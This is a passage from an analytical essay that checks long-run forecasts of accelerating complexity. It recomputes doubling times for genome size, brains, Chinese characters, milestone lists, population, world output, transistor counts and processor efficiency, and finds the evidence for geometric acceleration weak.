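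Adami also reviewed the 2006 article and called it "an example of how not to analyze data". He wrote that his own marathon times had improved along a straight line, but that he was not foolish enough to use four races to predict when he would break the world record. Sharov replied that he had not claimed a proof, only that the data were consistent with exponential growth.

The estimated doubling time also depends on which lineages are included. Sharov wants to follow the "best performing" organisms of each era, so he leaves out plants, partly because their functional genomes grew more slowly. By his method, bacterial genomes doubled only every 756 million years and those of archaea, the other main group of prokaryotes, every 1,080 million. A record for the most complex organism can rise or stay level but never fall, so it is weak evidence about organisms in general. The rule suits Potapov's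 question, which is about the leading systems, but Sharov applies it unevenly. For the two oldest groups he uses the smallest present-day genomes, which belong to parasites that may have lost genes. He chose them deliberately because smaller early genomes make the line steeper and the estimated origin of life more recent.

In *Relationship between Genome Size and Organismal Complexity* (2019, first published in 2010), Markov, Anisimov and Korotayev exclude parasites by using the smallest genome of a free-living species in each of nine nested groups, from all living things down to primates. Their estimates differ considerably from Sharov's. For example, they date mammals to 220 million years ago and give worms about a quarter as much essential DNA as he does. Yet their exponential fit has a doubling time of 363 million years, close to his.

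Markov and colleagues prefer a double exponential, which accounts for 98 percent of the variation in the logarithm of genome size, compared with 91 percent for a simple exponential, though an extra parameter always improves the fit. On this curve, genome size L grows at a rate proportional to L ln L, the same form as Kurzweil's term for the value of networks. Markov and colleagues explain this growth by noting that animals often form new genes by joining pieces of two old ones, and the number of possible pairs grows as the square of the number of genes. Their fitted constants give a doubling time of about 2.5 billion years when life began and about 100 million years now. The doubling time halves every 870 million years.

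Skladnev, Klykov and Kurakov (2013), in *Complication of Animal Genomes in the Course of the Evolution Slowed Down*, fit an S-shaped curve to the same nine points and find that growth slowed after the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms a little over 500 million years ago. Their model divides history into four phases with separate constants, so a close fit to nine points is unsurprising. But Markov and colleagues also see a slowdown once mammals appear. Applying the two-point formula to the Markov group's genome sizes gives a doubling time of 15 million years between the first chordates and the first vertebrates, when the whole genome was duplicating, and 400 million years between the first mammals and the first primates. Nine points are too few to tell whether growth is steady, speeding up or levelling off.

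Juckett (2026), in *Can the Timing of the Origin of Life Be Inferred from Trends*, uses a larger dataset of 25,987 genomes and gets a slope of 0.89, the same as Sharov's. Other features, such as gene number and cell volume, have doubling times of roughly 230 to 390 million years. Extended back in time, the lines on average reach very simple chemistry 8.6 billion years ago. The larger dataset has not settled the question, because Juckett sorts the genomes into a dozen groups, so the line is based on about a dozen dates, and he counts total DNA, which Sharov had rejected. He also assumes that living species still have the genome size their group started with.

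In a second article, *Estimates for the Prebiotic Reaction Volume Necessary for the Origin of Life*, Juckett (2026) extrapolates the number of living cells back to 9.0 billion years ago and defends a single slope as the simplest explanation. He thinks it is up to chemists to show that complexity could have grown much faster before life began. His lines all rest on much the same dates and the same assumption of steady growth, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

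Based on all this evidence, the average doubling time for the leading genomes is probably between 250 and 550 million years. This roughly twofold uncertainty is small compared with the drop in doubling time that follows.

### Brains, characters, papers and patents

Genome size stops being a useful measure of complexity for the most complex animals. Sharov and Gordon note that on their graph a human is no more complex than a mouse. They argue that animals came to store more and more of their abilities in the mind, and that the genome's role became building a brain that could learn.

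Sharov and Gordon use brain size because nobody knows how to measure the contents of a mind. They take data from a Wikipedia page on hominids, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives. A regression of the logarithm of brain size on each species' time of origin gives a doubling time of 3.2 million years. After adjusting for body size, they get 3.0 million years between chimpanzees and humans. However, a human brain is only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, which is fewer than two doublings and too few to distinguish exponential growth from linear growth. Sharov and Gordon also accept that the density and connections of neurons may matter more than volume.

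The next measure is the number of characters in written Chinese, which stands for the information that people share with each other. Sharov and Gordon use figures of 2,500 characters for the oracle bone script of 3,200 years ago and 47,000 for today, and report a doubling time of 825 years. But that 18.8-fold increase is 4.23 doublings, which over 3,200 years gives a doubling time of about 756 years. A doubling time of 825 years would require a period of nearly 3,500 years.

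The number of Chinese characters is a questionable measure of a culture's knowledge. Most of the 47,000 characters are rare, obsolete or variants of others, and a well-read person needs only several thousand. A language can also express new ideas without new characters. English has used about the same alphabet for centuries, so by this measure its complexity would hardly have grown.

Sharov and Gordon estimate the growth of modern civilization from two indicators that do not depend on one technology, since a single technology can grow much faster than civilization as a whole. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price found that the number of scientific publications doubled every 15 years between 1900 and 1960, and patent counts, again from Wikipedia, double about every 25 years. They conclude that the functional complexity of civilization doubles about once a generation, or roughly every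 20 years.

They also extend the publication curve backwards, which puts the origin of science at 1710, in Isaac Newton's lifetime. This is the only extrapolated origin in their article that can be checked against written records. The Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions* began in 1665, so the curve is at least 45 years, or three doublings, too late. That is quite good for a curve fitted to the twentieth century. Papers and patents are an uncertain measure of complexity, however. Few are exact copies, so they add to the length of a description of civilization, but many repeat each other's ideas, and a patent may describe something nobody ever builds.

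### Testing the claim that growth rates rise geometrically

If growth rates rise geometrically, each doubling time should be shorter than the one before by about the same factor. Neither Potapov nor Sharov and Gordon compared doubling times this way. This reconstruction puts the published doubling times in order and applies each speed-up once more to the latest figure of 20 years.

| Measure | Doubling time | Speed-up over the row above | Next doubling time after an equal speed-up |
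|---|---|---|---|
| Functional DNA | 376 million years | | |
| Hominid brain size | 3.2 million years | 118 | 2 months |
| Chinese characters | 825 years | 3,900 | 2 days |
| Civilization | 20 years | 41 | 6 months |

The largest speed-up is more than ninety times the smallest, whereas a geometric rise would need them to be roughly the same. Their geometric mean is 266, which would make the next doubling time about four weeks. All three results in the table are at or below Potapov's half year, which appears to support him, but a forecaster could use the same four numbers to defend any doubling time from two days to six months.

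The six-month result is also sensitive to the choice of inputs. With the corrected doubling time of 756 years for Chinese characters, it becomes 6.3 months, slightly over Potapov's limit. With the original 825 years, the result is nine months if civilization is represented by patents alone, which double every 25 years, and a little over three months if it is represented by publications alone. Computer hardware, for which Sharov and Gordon quote a doubling time of 18 months, would give one day.

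The next doubling time depends even more on the number of steps, as it did for neurons and transistors. Sharov and Gordon name seven ways of processing information that came after the genome: epigenetic memory (chemical marks on DNA that cells can rewrite), the primitive mind, the multicellular brain, language, books, computers and the Internet. They give doubling times for only a few stages. If the doubling time fell from 376 million years to 20 years in seven equal steps, each step sped growth up elevenfold, and the next doubling time would be 1.8 years. With four steps it would be under four months, and with five or more it would exceed half a year.

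A more fundamental reason to distrust the series is that every row measures something different. The first counts base pairs, the second brain size, the third written characters, and the fourth papers and patents. These measures share no common unit, so the 3,900-fold speed-up between the second and third rows compares growth in brain size with growth in the number of written characters. If Sharov and Gordon had measured early culture by the variety of stone tools, or brains by the number of connections, the speed-up factors would have differed by an unknown amount.

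None of the later measures shows this kind of acceleration on its own. Growth in genome size seems to have slowed after mammals appeared, just when brains were becoming more important. The brain and character figures are averages over a whole period, so they cannot show a change of pace within it. The dramatic speed-ups appear only where the series switches to a new measure, chosen because it was growing quickly at the time. This choice is partly justified, because if culture took over from genes as the main store of new abilities, a count of genes would miss most of what happened next. But choosing measures this way would probably make the series show acceleration even if the overall pace had risen much less.

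Sharov and Gordon themselves do not expect another speed-up. They believe that civilization has already been through its period of acceleration and that its doubling time will stay at about 20 years, partly because the genome's doubling time was stable for billions of years. This reason is not very convincing, because the genome's record shows at best how one store of information behaves, and in their own account the doubling time fell each time a new store took over.

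Their other reason is that shrinking populations, unemployment, environmental damage and the threat of war will slow technological progress. These problems could do so, but Sharov and Gordon do not estimate by how much, or explain why the result would be a constant doubling time of 20 years. They also expect human minds to become more closely integrated with computers, which is one of the transitions Potapov has in mind. Potapov assumes this transition would shorten the doubling time, as earlier ones did, while Sharov and Gordon assume it would not. Four doubling times, each in a different unit, are not enough to determine which assumption is correct.

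## Doubling times inferred from historical milestones, population and output

Sharov and Gordon's four doubling times have no common unit. A list of historical milestones seems to solve this problem by placing the first cells, cities and transistors on a single timeline. If the gaps between events keep shrinking, change is speeding up. Potapov relies on this kind of evidence when he cites Kurzweil's fifteen lists of key events. Others have looked for the same acceleration in population and economic output.

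### From a list of events to a growth curve

Kurzweil took his lists from the physicist Theodore Modis, who had collected them for an article published in 2002. As Modis (2012) explains in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, he gathered 302 events from fifteen timelines, including the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, and sorted them into time bins that get wider towards the past. He counted each cluster of events as one milestone and gave it the average date. This produced 28 milestones, from the big bang to one in 1995 that combines the Internet with the sequencing of the human genome.

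Kurzweil's chart plots the time from each event to the next against the age of the event. On logarithmic scales, the points fall roughly along a straight line towards the present. Modis goes further and turns the gaps into amounts of complexity. He assumes that a milestone is more important if it adds more complexity, and also if a longer period of stability follows it:

importance = complexity added × time to the next milestone

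He also assumes that all 28 milestones are equally important. The complexity that milestone i adds is then inversely proportional to the gap after it:

ΔCᵢ = I / ΔTᵢ

In Modis's curve, a milestone followed by a gap of 50 years adds twice as much complexity as one followed by a gap of 100 years. Modis never measures complexity independently, so the curve contains no information beyond the dates.

Modis does not calculate a doubling time, but his dates are enough to calculate one. The table sets I to 1, measures gaps in years and adds up complexity from the big bang. Calculating the last row also requires a date for the milestone after the Internet. The table uses 2023, the date he later gave for the arrival of AI.

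| From | To | Total complexity | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance (1461) | Industrial revolution (1777) | 0.006 to 0.014 | 258 years |
| Industrial revolution (1777) | Modern physics, cars, radio (1900) | 0.014 to 0.034 | 97 years |
| Modern physics, cars, radio (1900) | Transistor, nuclear energy (1950) | 0.034 to 0.056 | 69 years |
| Transistor, nuclear energy (1950) | Internet (1995) | 0.056 to 0.092 | 64 years |

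By this measure, complexity now doubles in about a lifetime, which is more than a hundred times slower than Potapov's prediction requires. The doubling time has also almost stopped shrinking.

Modis acknowledges weaknesses in his data. Only twelve of the fifteen timelines were independent. One came without dates, which he added himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. One source was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted on the Internet. Only Sagan's timeline gives dates for the whole period. Kurzweil used the same data, so his chart and Modis's curve count as one piece of evidence.

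### Why shrinking gaps lead to a finite date

The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled a separate list of twenty "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life 4 billion years ago to the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. He describes their dates with a formula:

tₙ = t* − T/αⁿ

Here tₙ is the date of revolution number n, counting the origin of life as number 0, T is the time from the origin of life to the final date t*, and α is the factor by which the remaining time shrinks at each step. Panov estimates α at 2.67.

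The gap after revolution n is T(1 − 1/α)/αⁿ, so each gap is 1/α, or 37 percent, of the one before. Adding up all the gaps gives

T(1 − 1/α) · (1 + 1/α + 1/α² + …) = T

because the series in the second bracket adds up to 1/(1 − 1/α). Infinitely many revolutions therefore fit into the 4 billion years before t*. Panov put t* at 2004.

With α at 2.67 and T at 4 billion years, the formula dates the rise of oxygen to 1.5 billion years ago, which matches Panov's list. But it dates the start of farming to about 30,000 years ago, while the list has 9,000 to 12,000. A threefold error is hard to see on a chart that covers more than eight powers of ten.

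In 2018 Korotayev fitted curves to both lists in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*. He divided one by each gap to get a rate, y, in milestones per year. For the Modis list, which he used without the big bang, as Kurzweil had, the best fit is

y = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

This curve gives about one milestone per thousand years in 29 CE and one per hundred years in 1829. Panov's list gives nearly the same curve, with a numerator of 1.886 and a singularity in 2027. Both fits account for about 99.9 percent of the variation.

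Kurzweil calls the acceleration exponential, and Korotayev objects that an exponential curve never reaches infinity. Part of the confusion comes from whether growth is plotted against milestone number or calendar time. The complexity added per milestone grows roughly exponentially with the milestone's number. But the milestones arrive faster and faster, so the same growth plotted against calendar time becomes infinite at a definite date.

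The near-perfect fits are less remarkable than they look. The time left before the singularity is the sum of all the later gaps, and with Panov's α the next gap makes up 62 percent of that sum. Korotayev's regression therefore partly compares each gap with itself. The singularity date also depends on the method, since Panov and Korotayev used the same list and arrived at dates 23 years apart.

Korotayev's hyperbola describes the rate at which milestones arrive, which is not the same as complexity. He treats complexity as the number of milestones so far, with each adding one level. This number grows much more slowly, as

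n = A − C ln(2027 − t)

where A and C are constants. Whenever the remaining time halves, the rate doubles, but by Panov's α the count rises by only about 0.7. On Panov's list the count went from 9 to 18 between 400,000 years ago and 1950, so its last full doubling took 400,000 years. Modis's rule gives 64 years for much the same history.

### The population curve and its failure

People are a clearer unit than milestones, which historians can dispute. In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the previous two thousand years. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Their forecast was conditional on growth continuing as before, and TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not believe the population would become infinite and used the equation to make a point.

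The usual explanation for such a curve is feedback between people and technology. More people means more inventors, and better technology allows more people to live. If the percentage growth rate is proportional to the population, then

dN/dt = N²/C

and the solution is the hyperbola N = C/(t* − t). With t* at 2027, its doubling time in year t is (2027 − t)/2. The table uses Korotayev's constant, 215 billion, and compares the curve with rounded population figures.

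| Start of year | Curve | Actual population | Doubling time on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3.2 billion | 3.0 billion | 33.5 years |
| 1970 | 3.8 billion | 3.7 billion | 28.5 years |
| 2000 | 8.0 billion | 6.1 billion | 13.5 years |
| 2018 | 24 billion | 7.7 billion | 4.5 years |
| 2026 | 215 billion | 8.3 billion | 6 months |

When Potapov published his prediction in 2018, the curve's doubling time was four and a half years. It fell to his limit of half a year at the start of 2026. By then the actual population was growing by less than one percent a year, which corresponds to a doubling time of about eighty years. The population will probably never double again; according to Correio do Estado's *Cientistas fazem previsão assustadora sobre o fim do mundo* (2026), the United Nations expects it to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

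Accounts differ on when the population left the curve, partly because some compare growth rates and others compare population size. On the curve, the growth rate is 1/(2027 − t), which passes 2 percent in 1977. Actual growth peaked at about 2 percent in the late 1960s and then declined, so it fell below the curve's rate in the 1970s. But the population had grown faster than the curve during the 1960s, so its size was above the curve. According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, it was still above the curve in 1994 with the original constants, which are a little lower than Korotayev's. Growth slowed because births fell. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) puts the world birth rate at slightly less than half its 1960 level.

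The date was never very firm. The web page *End of the world in 2026?* lets readers adjust the curve and suggests a version that fits the data reasonably well with a singularity around 2100. The forecast failed because people began to have fewer children, not because it had the wrong date. The curve fitted almost two thousand years of estimates, but within two decades of publication the growth rate had fallen below it, and no one could have predicted this from the earlier figures.

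Korotayev concludes that a singularity in a fitted curve marks roughly when the old pattern ends. He expects milestones to follow population, with growth slowing instead of exploding, and thinks the slowdown began in the 1970s. He cites several others who reached similar conclusions. Sergey Grinchenko calculated a singularity in 1981 and treated the years after it as a period of deceleration. David LePoire attributes a slowdown to expensive energy, fewer fundamental discoveries in physics and the cost of looking after the environment.

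Korotayev links milestones to population on the basis of calculations by Alexey Fomin. During human history, the population grew about 2.5- to 2.8-fold between one of Panov's revolutions and the next, and the gaps between revolutions shrank by about the same factor. The rate of milestones would then be proportional to the number of people. If this still held, today's population would produce one milestone every 14 to 26 years, depending on whether the rate is assigned to the start or the middle of each gap. At the projected population peak, the rate would be only about a quarter higher. This forecast is more useful than an infinite rate in 2027, but it assumes that only people make discoveries. Potapov's most likely candidates for the next transition include artificial general intelligence, and with it the rate would no longer be proportional to population.

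### Modis's S-shaped curve

In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2022) reaches a similar conclusion from his own list of milestones. He compares two curves for the complexity added by each milestone, an exponential and the bell-shaped curve that describes the growth rate of a logistic. The curves give very different forecasts, but they fit most of the past about equally well because a logistic starts out exponential. The exponential does overshoot the latest point.

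| Milestone | Exponential fit | Logistic fit |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30 | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31 | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32 | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33 | 2021 | 2515 |

Modis had published these dates by 2012, so most of them were forecasts. By his count, none of the five milestones in the exponential column occurred, and he concludes that growth follows a logistic. His count is fairly safe, because even by a generous standard it is hard to find five events between 2009 and 2021 that each rank with the printing press. However, the failure of one exponential curve does not establish a logistic, because the milestones would also have missed those dates if growth were accelerating more slowly.

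*Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) counts AI as a milestone and dates it to 2023, ten years earlier than the earlier logistic had forecast. Modis kept only human history, from the control of fire onwards, and drew up a new list of 128 events. ChatGPT supplied 25 of them, which he checked and edited. The 128 events form 14 clusters, the last of which is AI. The new logistic puts the next milestone in 2050 to 2052 and the one after that in 2085 to 2092.

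A milestone well before 2050 that most historians ranked with the Internet would count against this forecast and favour continued acceleration. Early in the new curve, each milestone adds about 2.2 times as much complexity as the one before, so the gaps between milestones shrink by the same factor. The Internet and AI were 28 years apart, so if the early trend resumed, the next milestone would come just under 13 years after AI, around 2036.

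It is hard to decide what counts as a new event. Modis combines electricity, radio, cars, aeroplanes and the First World War in a single milestone, so he could also treat several decades of advances in AI as part of the 2023 milestone. In 2012 he cited a suggestion that he add Facebook to his list as an example of how people overrate recent events. The 2025 list includes social media in the same milestone as AI. Without a rule agreed in advance, supporters of either curve could probably find milestones that fit it.

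Modis also forecasts that complexity will soon decline, but he uses "complexity" for the amount each milestone adds and "entropy" for the total. Every milestone adds a positive amount in his formula, so the total keeps rising even if each addition is smaller than the last. In the ordinary sense of the word, he is forecasting that complexity will grow more slowly.

### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), Hanson divides history into periods of steady exponential growth, with a jump to a faster rate between them, instead of using a single smooth curve. He measures world product, the total value of goods and services, back to two million BC. Open Philanthropy credits him with being the first to study output, instead of population, over such a long time.

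To join two modes with outputs x and y, Hanson uses the formula

C = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

When a is 1, the two outputs add up. A higher a makes the change from one mode to the next more sudden, and an a close to 0 makes it very gradual. In his best fit, a is 2.4 for the switch to farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour. It is 0.094 for the switch to industry, which helped farming as well as replacing it. The table lists the modes and, as an earlier comparison, the growth of the largest animal brains.

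| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 150-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | 250-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 140-fold |

If the next mode brings another speed-up of the same size, world product will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson's dates for the transition depend on what he assumes the modes have in common. If each mode lasts for a similar number of its own doublings, the transition comes in 2067, 2075 or 2120. If he instead bases the dates on how much the whole economy grew in each mode, two of the three, 1976 and 1996, had already passed when he wrote.

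This calculation uses the same arithmetic as the test of Sharov and Gordon's series, but with better inputs. Growth in the hunting, farming and industry eras is measured in the same unit, and the speed-ups are similar. But brain size is not an economic quantity, so only two of the three speed-ups compare growth measured in the same unit. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* considers the extrapolation a reasonable best guess but sees no strong reason for growth modes to follow a regular pattern.

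The two-week figure also depends on the choice of model. Hanson tried a plain sum of four exponentials, which fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent instead of 1.7. In this model the economy currently doubles every 15 years, and the next doubling time could be about 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. Two of these values are longer than Potapov's half year. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message from June 1998, Hanson (1998) gave a range of one month to four years. In the abstract of the December 2000 version, he wrote that the evidence "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days.

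Enough time has passed to check Hanson's preferred model. When an old and a new mode contribute equally, his formula makes the economy grow at the average of their two rates. For 2020 this means a doubling time of about 12.5 years, or almost 6 percent growth a year. The world economy has been growing by about 3 percent a year, which doubles it in 23 years. If 23 years is the true doubling time of the industrial mode, industry sped up growth only 40-fold. Another 40-fold speed-up would give a doubling time of seven months, and a 250-fold speed-up, like the one at the start of farming, would give five weeks. Hanson's method can therefore still give a doubling time below Potapov's limit, but it no longer always does.

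### How good the ancient data are

Hanson's doubling time for hunting depends on very few numbers. For the period before 10,000 BC, he used two population estimates, of about 10,000 people two million years ago and about half a million around 750,000 BC. The two-point formula gives a doubling time of 221,000 years from these figures alone, almost exactly his result. He took his later figures from the economist Brad De Long, who had calculated ancient output from ancient population, so for most of history Hanson's curve is a population curve in different units.

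Many of the population figures come from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). McEvedy and Jones joked that they had not pulled their figures out of the sky, "well, not often". In an interview with the Long Now Foundation, the economic historian Timothy Guinnane criticised economists who treat these figures as measurements. The atlas often infers a country's population from the supposed size of its economy, so later researchers who use that population to estimate the economy end up with McEvedy and Jones's original assumption.

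The same circularity could affect the shape of the curve. Book and Sword's *Economists vs Historians on Economic History* (2015), a post on a history blog, points out that such estimates tend to assume exponential growth, so they cannot show that growth was exponential. It adds that serious estimates differ by a factor of three for the Roman Empire under Augustus and twenty for the Americas in 1492.

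Errors of this size have little effect on the difference in growth rates between farming and industry. By Hanson's figures, farming doubled world product 7.6 times. If the total growth were wrong by up to a factor of three, the number of doublings would be between 6.0 and 9.2, and the doubling time between 750 and 1,150 years. The industrial economy would still be growing dozens of times faster than the farming economy.

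They do matter for deciding whether growth accelerated smoothly or in jumps. Hanson's best hyperbola reaches infinity in 2004 and has an average error of 10 percent, compared with less than 2 percent for his growth modes. But the growth modes have more adjustable constants, which always helps a fit. David Roodman, who built a model of smooth acceleration for Open Philanthropy, discusses the problem in a comment on Ben Garfinkel's forum post *Does economic history point toward a singularity*. In Roodman's model, the growth rate is proportional to output raised to a power B, and output becomes infinite at a finite date if B is above zero. He estimates that B has been about 0.55 since 10,000 BC, so each doubling of output takes 68 percent as long as the one before.

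Roodman accepts that jumps may describe history better. When he fitted his model to data up to 1700, it gave only about a one in ten chance that output would be as high as it was in 1820. He also thinks Hanson's modes imply a singularity. If a mode with a doubling time of days or weeks can follow the present one, another could follow it within days and double the economy in seconds. The logic is fair, but it also shows how easily assuming repeated speed-ups produces an absurd result.

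### Whether people simply list more recent events

Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher, and several others share Sandberg's objection that people know recent events better and overrate them, so any milestone list will become denser towards the present. Modis made the same point in 2012 when he asked whether anyone would remember the Internet in a thousand years. He thought this effect alone could explain the exponential pattern of his milestones.

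A made-up list illustrates how strong the effect could be. Suppose a historian picks one event from a billion years before 2000, one from 100 million years before, one from 10 million, and so on down to ten years. The gap after each event is 90 percent of the time that remained until 2000, so the rate of milestones in year t follows the curve 1.11/(2000 − t) exactly, with a singularity in 2000, whichever events the historian picks. Counting back from 1900 instead would put the singularity in 1900.

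Korotayev himself doubted the lists and took them seriously only after he saw how well the two agreed. Modis worked in Geneva and Panov in Moscow, neither knew of the other's work, and they had no sources in common. Modis relied on books and websites in English and Panov mostly on Russian science, but the two hyperbolas are almost identical.

This reply would be stronger if the lists contained the same events. In Korotayev's own comparison, only one milestone, the origin of life, has more or less the same name and date in both. Between the Cambrian explosion and the appearance of modern humans, the lists have little in common. If different events produce the same curve, the most likely explanation is that both authors spaced their events similarly. Using separate sources does not prevent this, because Russian and English textbooks both devote more pages to the last five hundred years than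 to any five hundred years of the Stone Age.

Modis replies differently in his 2025 paper, arguing that people do not forget events of the very highest importance, and that his forecast depends mainly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short for anyone to have forgotten much. But the objection is also that people overrate what is new, which would affect the most recent milestones most. Six milestones are also very little data for fitting a curve with three adjustable constants.

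If the lists mainly reflect their authors' viewpoint, the special date should move forward as time passes, and there are some signs that it does. In Modis's first study, the peak of the curve fell in the mid-1990s. In the 2025 study, it falls three quarters of the way from the Internet milestone to the AI milestone, or around 2016. The peak moved by about twenty years in the 23 years between the studies. In 1909, the historian Henry Adams calculated a singularity for 1921, although a second version of his calculation gave 2025.

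The objection does not apply to population and output in the last few centuries, for which reasonably good records exist. World product doubled about once a millennium in the farming era and now doubles about once a generation, and bias in what people remember cannot explain the difference. So growth did accelerate up to the 1970s. The milestone lists add little to this evidence, and their singularity dates probably depend more on when the lists were compiled than on what will happen next.

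## Growth in the size of computer hardware and software

Counting transistors or lines of code does not require judging their importance, so these counts avoid the main weakness of milestone lists. They are also close to Potapov's subject, since he cites transistor counts as evidence and software handles most of the control in modern control systems.

### Transistors on a chip

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, plotted the number of components on chips from 1959 onwards on a logarithmic scale, and the points fell roughly on a straight line. According to Communications of the ACM, he extended the line from 64 components in 1965 to about 65,000 in 1975, a doubling every year, and the forecast came true. In 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to two years. The often-quoted figure of 18 months comes from his colleague David House and refers to speed.

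The two-year doubling time has remained accurate. Shiltsev (2011), in *On Phenomenology of Complex Scientific Systems*, fitted an exponential to the number of transistors per chip from 1971 to 2009. The number grew by a factor of e (about 2.72) every 2.7 years, so it doubled every 1.9 years. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971. Nvidia's Blackwell processor, announced in 2024, has 208 billion on two joined pieces of silicon. By the two-point formula, the number on a single piece doubled every 2.1 years.

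Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second, stopped growing much earlier. In 1974 Robert Dennard's team at IBM worked out how to shrink transistors without producing more heat per unit of area. Smaller transistors switch faster and need shorter wires, so engineers could raise the clock speed, from about 5 million steps per second in 1981 to 2 billion in 2000. In the 1990s the method began to fail, because very small transistors leak current and produce more heat than Dennard had predicted. Stronger cooling would have cost too much, and clock speed levelled off at about 3.5 billion steps per second in 2002.

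The number of transistors on a chip and its clock speed doubled at similar rates for two decades, until clock speed stopped doubling. Chipmakers then used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on one chip. This speeds up a program only if its work can be divided. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, even a million cores cannot make it more than ten times faster.

Communications of the ACM attributes the long run of doublings in transistor counts partly to chips being made of many identical parts. Engineers can fit twice as many parts on a chip by making each one about 30 percent shorter and narrower, whereas a car has no such part to shrink. But much of a modern processor is memory, in which one small circuit repeats millions of times, so the length of a chip's shortest description has probably doubled more slowly than its transistor count.

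The magazine cites an estimate that chip parts could keep shrinking until about 2036, when they would approach the Compton wavelength of an electron. That looks far too optimistic, since this wavelength is roughly a hundredth of the width of a silicon atom. Long before then, further growth will have to come from stacking chips or joining them, as Nvidia has already done.

### One chip and all the world's chips

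Total computing capacity can grow faster than the capacity of any single chip, because factories also make more chips. *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2011) estimates the capacity of all the world's devices from 1986 to 2007.

| Capacity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose computing | 58% | 18 months |
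| Two-way telecommunication | 28% | 34 months |
| Storage | 23% | 40 months |
| Broadcasting | 6% | 12 years |

Hilbert and López found even faster growth in the computing capacity of chips dedicated to particular tasks, such as graphics processors and the controllers inside appliances. Capacity per person doubled every 14 months. This category is the most relevant to cybernetic systems, but the figure is the world's total capacity divided by its population, so it also rises when factories make more copies of the same appliance.

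Counting copies also distorts comparisons with living things. UC Davis' *Our Cyborg Future* quotes Hilbert and López, who compare the 2.4 × 10²¹ bits that humanity stored in 2007 with the roughly 10²³ bits in one adult's DNA. The DNA figure counts nearly the same genome about ten trillion times, once for each cell that has one. A single copy contains about six billion bits and fits on a DVD. The storage figure also counts copies. Hilbert and López express it in optimally compressed bytes, which removes repetition within a file, but they still count a film on a million discs a million times.

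The same article describes the world's storage as 15 piles of books reaching from the Earth to the Sun in 2007 and 4,500 such piles in 2014, which would mean that storage doubled every ten months. At 23 percent a year, it would have grown only about fourfold in those seven years, so the two figures were probably calculated differently.

A supercomputer is one machine with many processors, so it falls in scale between a single chip and the world total. According to Shiltsev's fit, the speed of the fastest computers doubled every 13 months from 1993 to 2010, much faster than the number of transistors per chip. He explains that speed is the product of several factors, including architecture and the links between processors, and that engineers can improve all of them at once.

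### Measuring a processor's organization

The physicist Georgi Georgiev and his colleagues tried to measure how well organized a processor is instead of counting its parts. Their measure uses action, which for their purposes is energy multiplied by time. The smallest unit of action is Planck's constant, h. They define organization, α, as the number of events per unit of action, and for a processor an event is one computation:

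α = h × (instructions per second) / (power)

Power is energy per second, so the fraction is the number of instructions per joule. Multiplying by h changes the unit but not the growth rate, so α is in effect the processor's energy efficiency.

*Mechanism of Organization Increase in Complex Systems* (Georgiev, Henry and colleagues, 2013) fitted an exponential to data from Intel's specifications for desktop and laptop processors from 1971 to 2011. Its growth rate of 6.5 × 10⁻⁹ per second corresponds to a doubling time of 3.4 years. *Exponential Self-Organization and Moore's Law* (Georgiev, Chatterjee and Iannacchione, 2016) extended the data to 2013. Its growth rates correspond to doubling times of 2.8 years for organization, 2.1 years for transistors, 1.8 years for instructions per second and 4.7 years for power.

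The shape of the curve was uncertain even for such a simple quantity. *Increase of Organization in Complex Systems* (Georgiev, Daly and colleagues, 2012), the first version of the study, covered only single-core processors and reported double exponential growth.

The result depends mostly on equating organization with efficiency. Halving the power that a chip needs for the same work would double its organization but lower Chaisson's energy rate density. The calculation also treats instructions from 1971 and 2013 as equivalent, although a modern instruction can process several numbers at once. It leaves out phone and tablet processors, partly because they fall below the trend line, and this omission makes the fit look better.

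Georgiev and colleagues explain the growth by positive feedback between organization and total action per second, Q, which for a processor is its power divided by h:

dα/dt = aQ

dQ/dt = bα

Here a and b are positive constants. Both quantities eventually grow in proportion to e^(√(ab)·t), so they should double equally fast. In the data, organization doubles every 2.8 years and power every 4.7 years. The processors' growth was roughly exponential, as the equations predict, but the difference in doubling times counts against this explanation. *Why and How do Complex Systems Self-Organize at All* (2024) applies the same measure and a larger version of the model to a computer simulation, which cannot show whether the model describes real processors.

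### The size of single programs

The same chip can run a toy or a spacecraft, depending on its program, so lines of code are probably the closest available measure of a designed control system's complexity.

Starting in the 1970s, the computer scientist Meir Lehman formulated eight laws of software evolution. According to these laws, a program in regular use has to keep changing and growing to satisfy its users, and it becomes more complex unless its developers work to simplify it. The laws do not specify a doubling time. Across nine open-source projects with 108 years of combined history, only two of the laws, continuing change and continuing growth, held for every program.

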